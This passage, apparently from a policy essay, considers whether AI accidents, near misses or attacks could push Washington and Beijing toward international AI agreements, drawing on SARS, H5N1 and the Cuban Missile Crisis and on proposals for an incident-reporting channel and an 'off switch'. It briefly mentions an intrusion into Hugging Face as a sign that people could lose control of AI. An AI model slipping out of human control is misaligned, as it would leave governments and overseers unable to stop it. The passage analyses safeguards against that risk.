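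Such an accident would have to become known, however, and the secret accidents that would best show the need for a rule are also the ones outsiders are least likely to hear about. During the SARS outbreak, a doctor in Beijing wrote to journalists, and WHO's staff could compare rumours with official figures. An engineer who revealed an accident in a secret AI project would be easier to identify, because very few people would know about it. Foreign intelligence services might find out but keep quiet to protect their sources.

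A deliberate attack would attract more money and more powerful supporters, as the anthrax letters did for disease surveillance. Whether it led to an agreement would depend largely on who carried it out. If terrorists used a freely available AI model to make a new pathogen, another of Tan's examples, Washington and Beijing would both be potential victims and might agree on controls over such models. If each suspected the other, an attack would be more likely to divide them. Bessent already says AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and concludes that American laboratories must stay ahead.

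The health negotiators avoided this problem in 2005 by making the disputed article cover unexpected events of any origin. An AI agreement could similarly require governments to report a serious incident before anyone knows whether it was an accident, a crime or an act of war. Governments could then ask for help without accusing anyone or admitting anything.

Near misses seem to help most when governments are already negotiating. H5N1 changed no international law in 1997 but may have helped governments finish a nearly complete text in 2005. The intrusion into Hugging Face did real damage, but it was a near miss as a sign that people could lose control of AI, and it came when governments had no text to finish.

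The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is a stronger precedent. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke argues that because states strongly believed in such dangers, they later accepted inspections that would otherwise have seemed too costly or intrusive. Kennedy had seen the danger for himself, and everyone understood what a nuclear war would mean. After an AI near miss, however, experts would probably disagree about how close the world had come to disaster, as they disagreed about how many people H5N1 might kill. Governments that did not want an agreement could choose the lowest estimate.

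### A faster race or a bad agreement

A shock could also lead governments to take over the race to build advanced AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a national project in which the US government would try to build it before its rivals and then control its development worldwide. They think this would carry a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI. But a president might find the project attractive after an accident in another country, because it would seem to offer both safety and victory. In Tan's model, too, a disaster puts the most pressure on governments that consider themselves more careful than their rivals.

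Barnett and Scher want states to prepare an "off switch": the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere if governments ever decide to. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that the present course will probably end in catastrophe. Preparing early would make sense even to people who think a halt is unlikely, because the governments that accepted new health rules in 2005 relied on a plan that WHO had drawn up before SARS. But rivals might fear that whoever controlled the off switch could use it against them, which would make it harder to build than a system for reporting diseases.

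A hasty agreement could do harm in other ways. Without inspections, it might give states that cheated an advantage over those that obeyed it, as the Biological Weapons Convention did when the Soviet Union broke it. It might also reassure people without changing much. The understanding reached in Shenzhen requires human involvement in "major" military actions, but nobody has published a definition of "major" or said what the human must do. Liao, who welcomes the understanding, warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

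Weak agreements sometimes grow stronger. A channel for reporting incidents could give officials in Washington and Beijing experience of working together, and WHO's outbreak network began without binding rules. But a badly chosen rule can last a long time, as the short list of diseases did in health law. The AI researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think a limit on computation might need revising every couple of months, whereas revising the health regulations took ten years.
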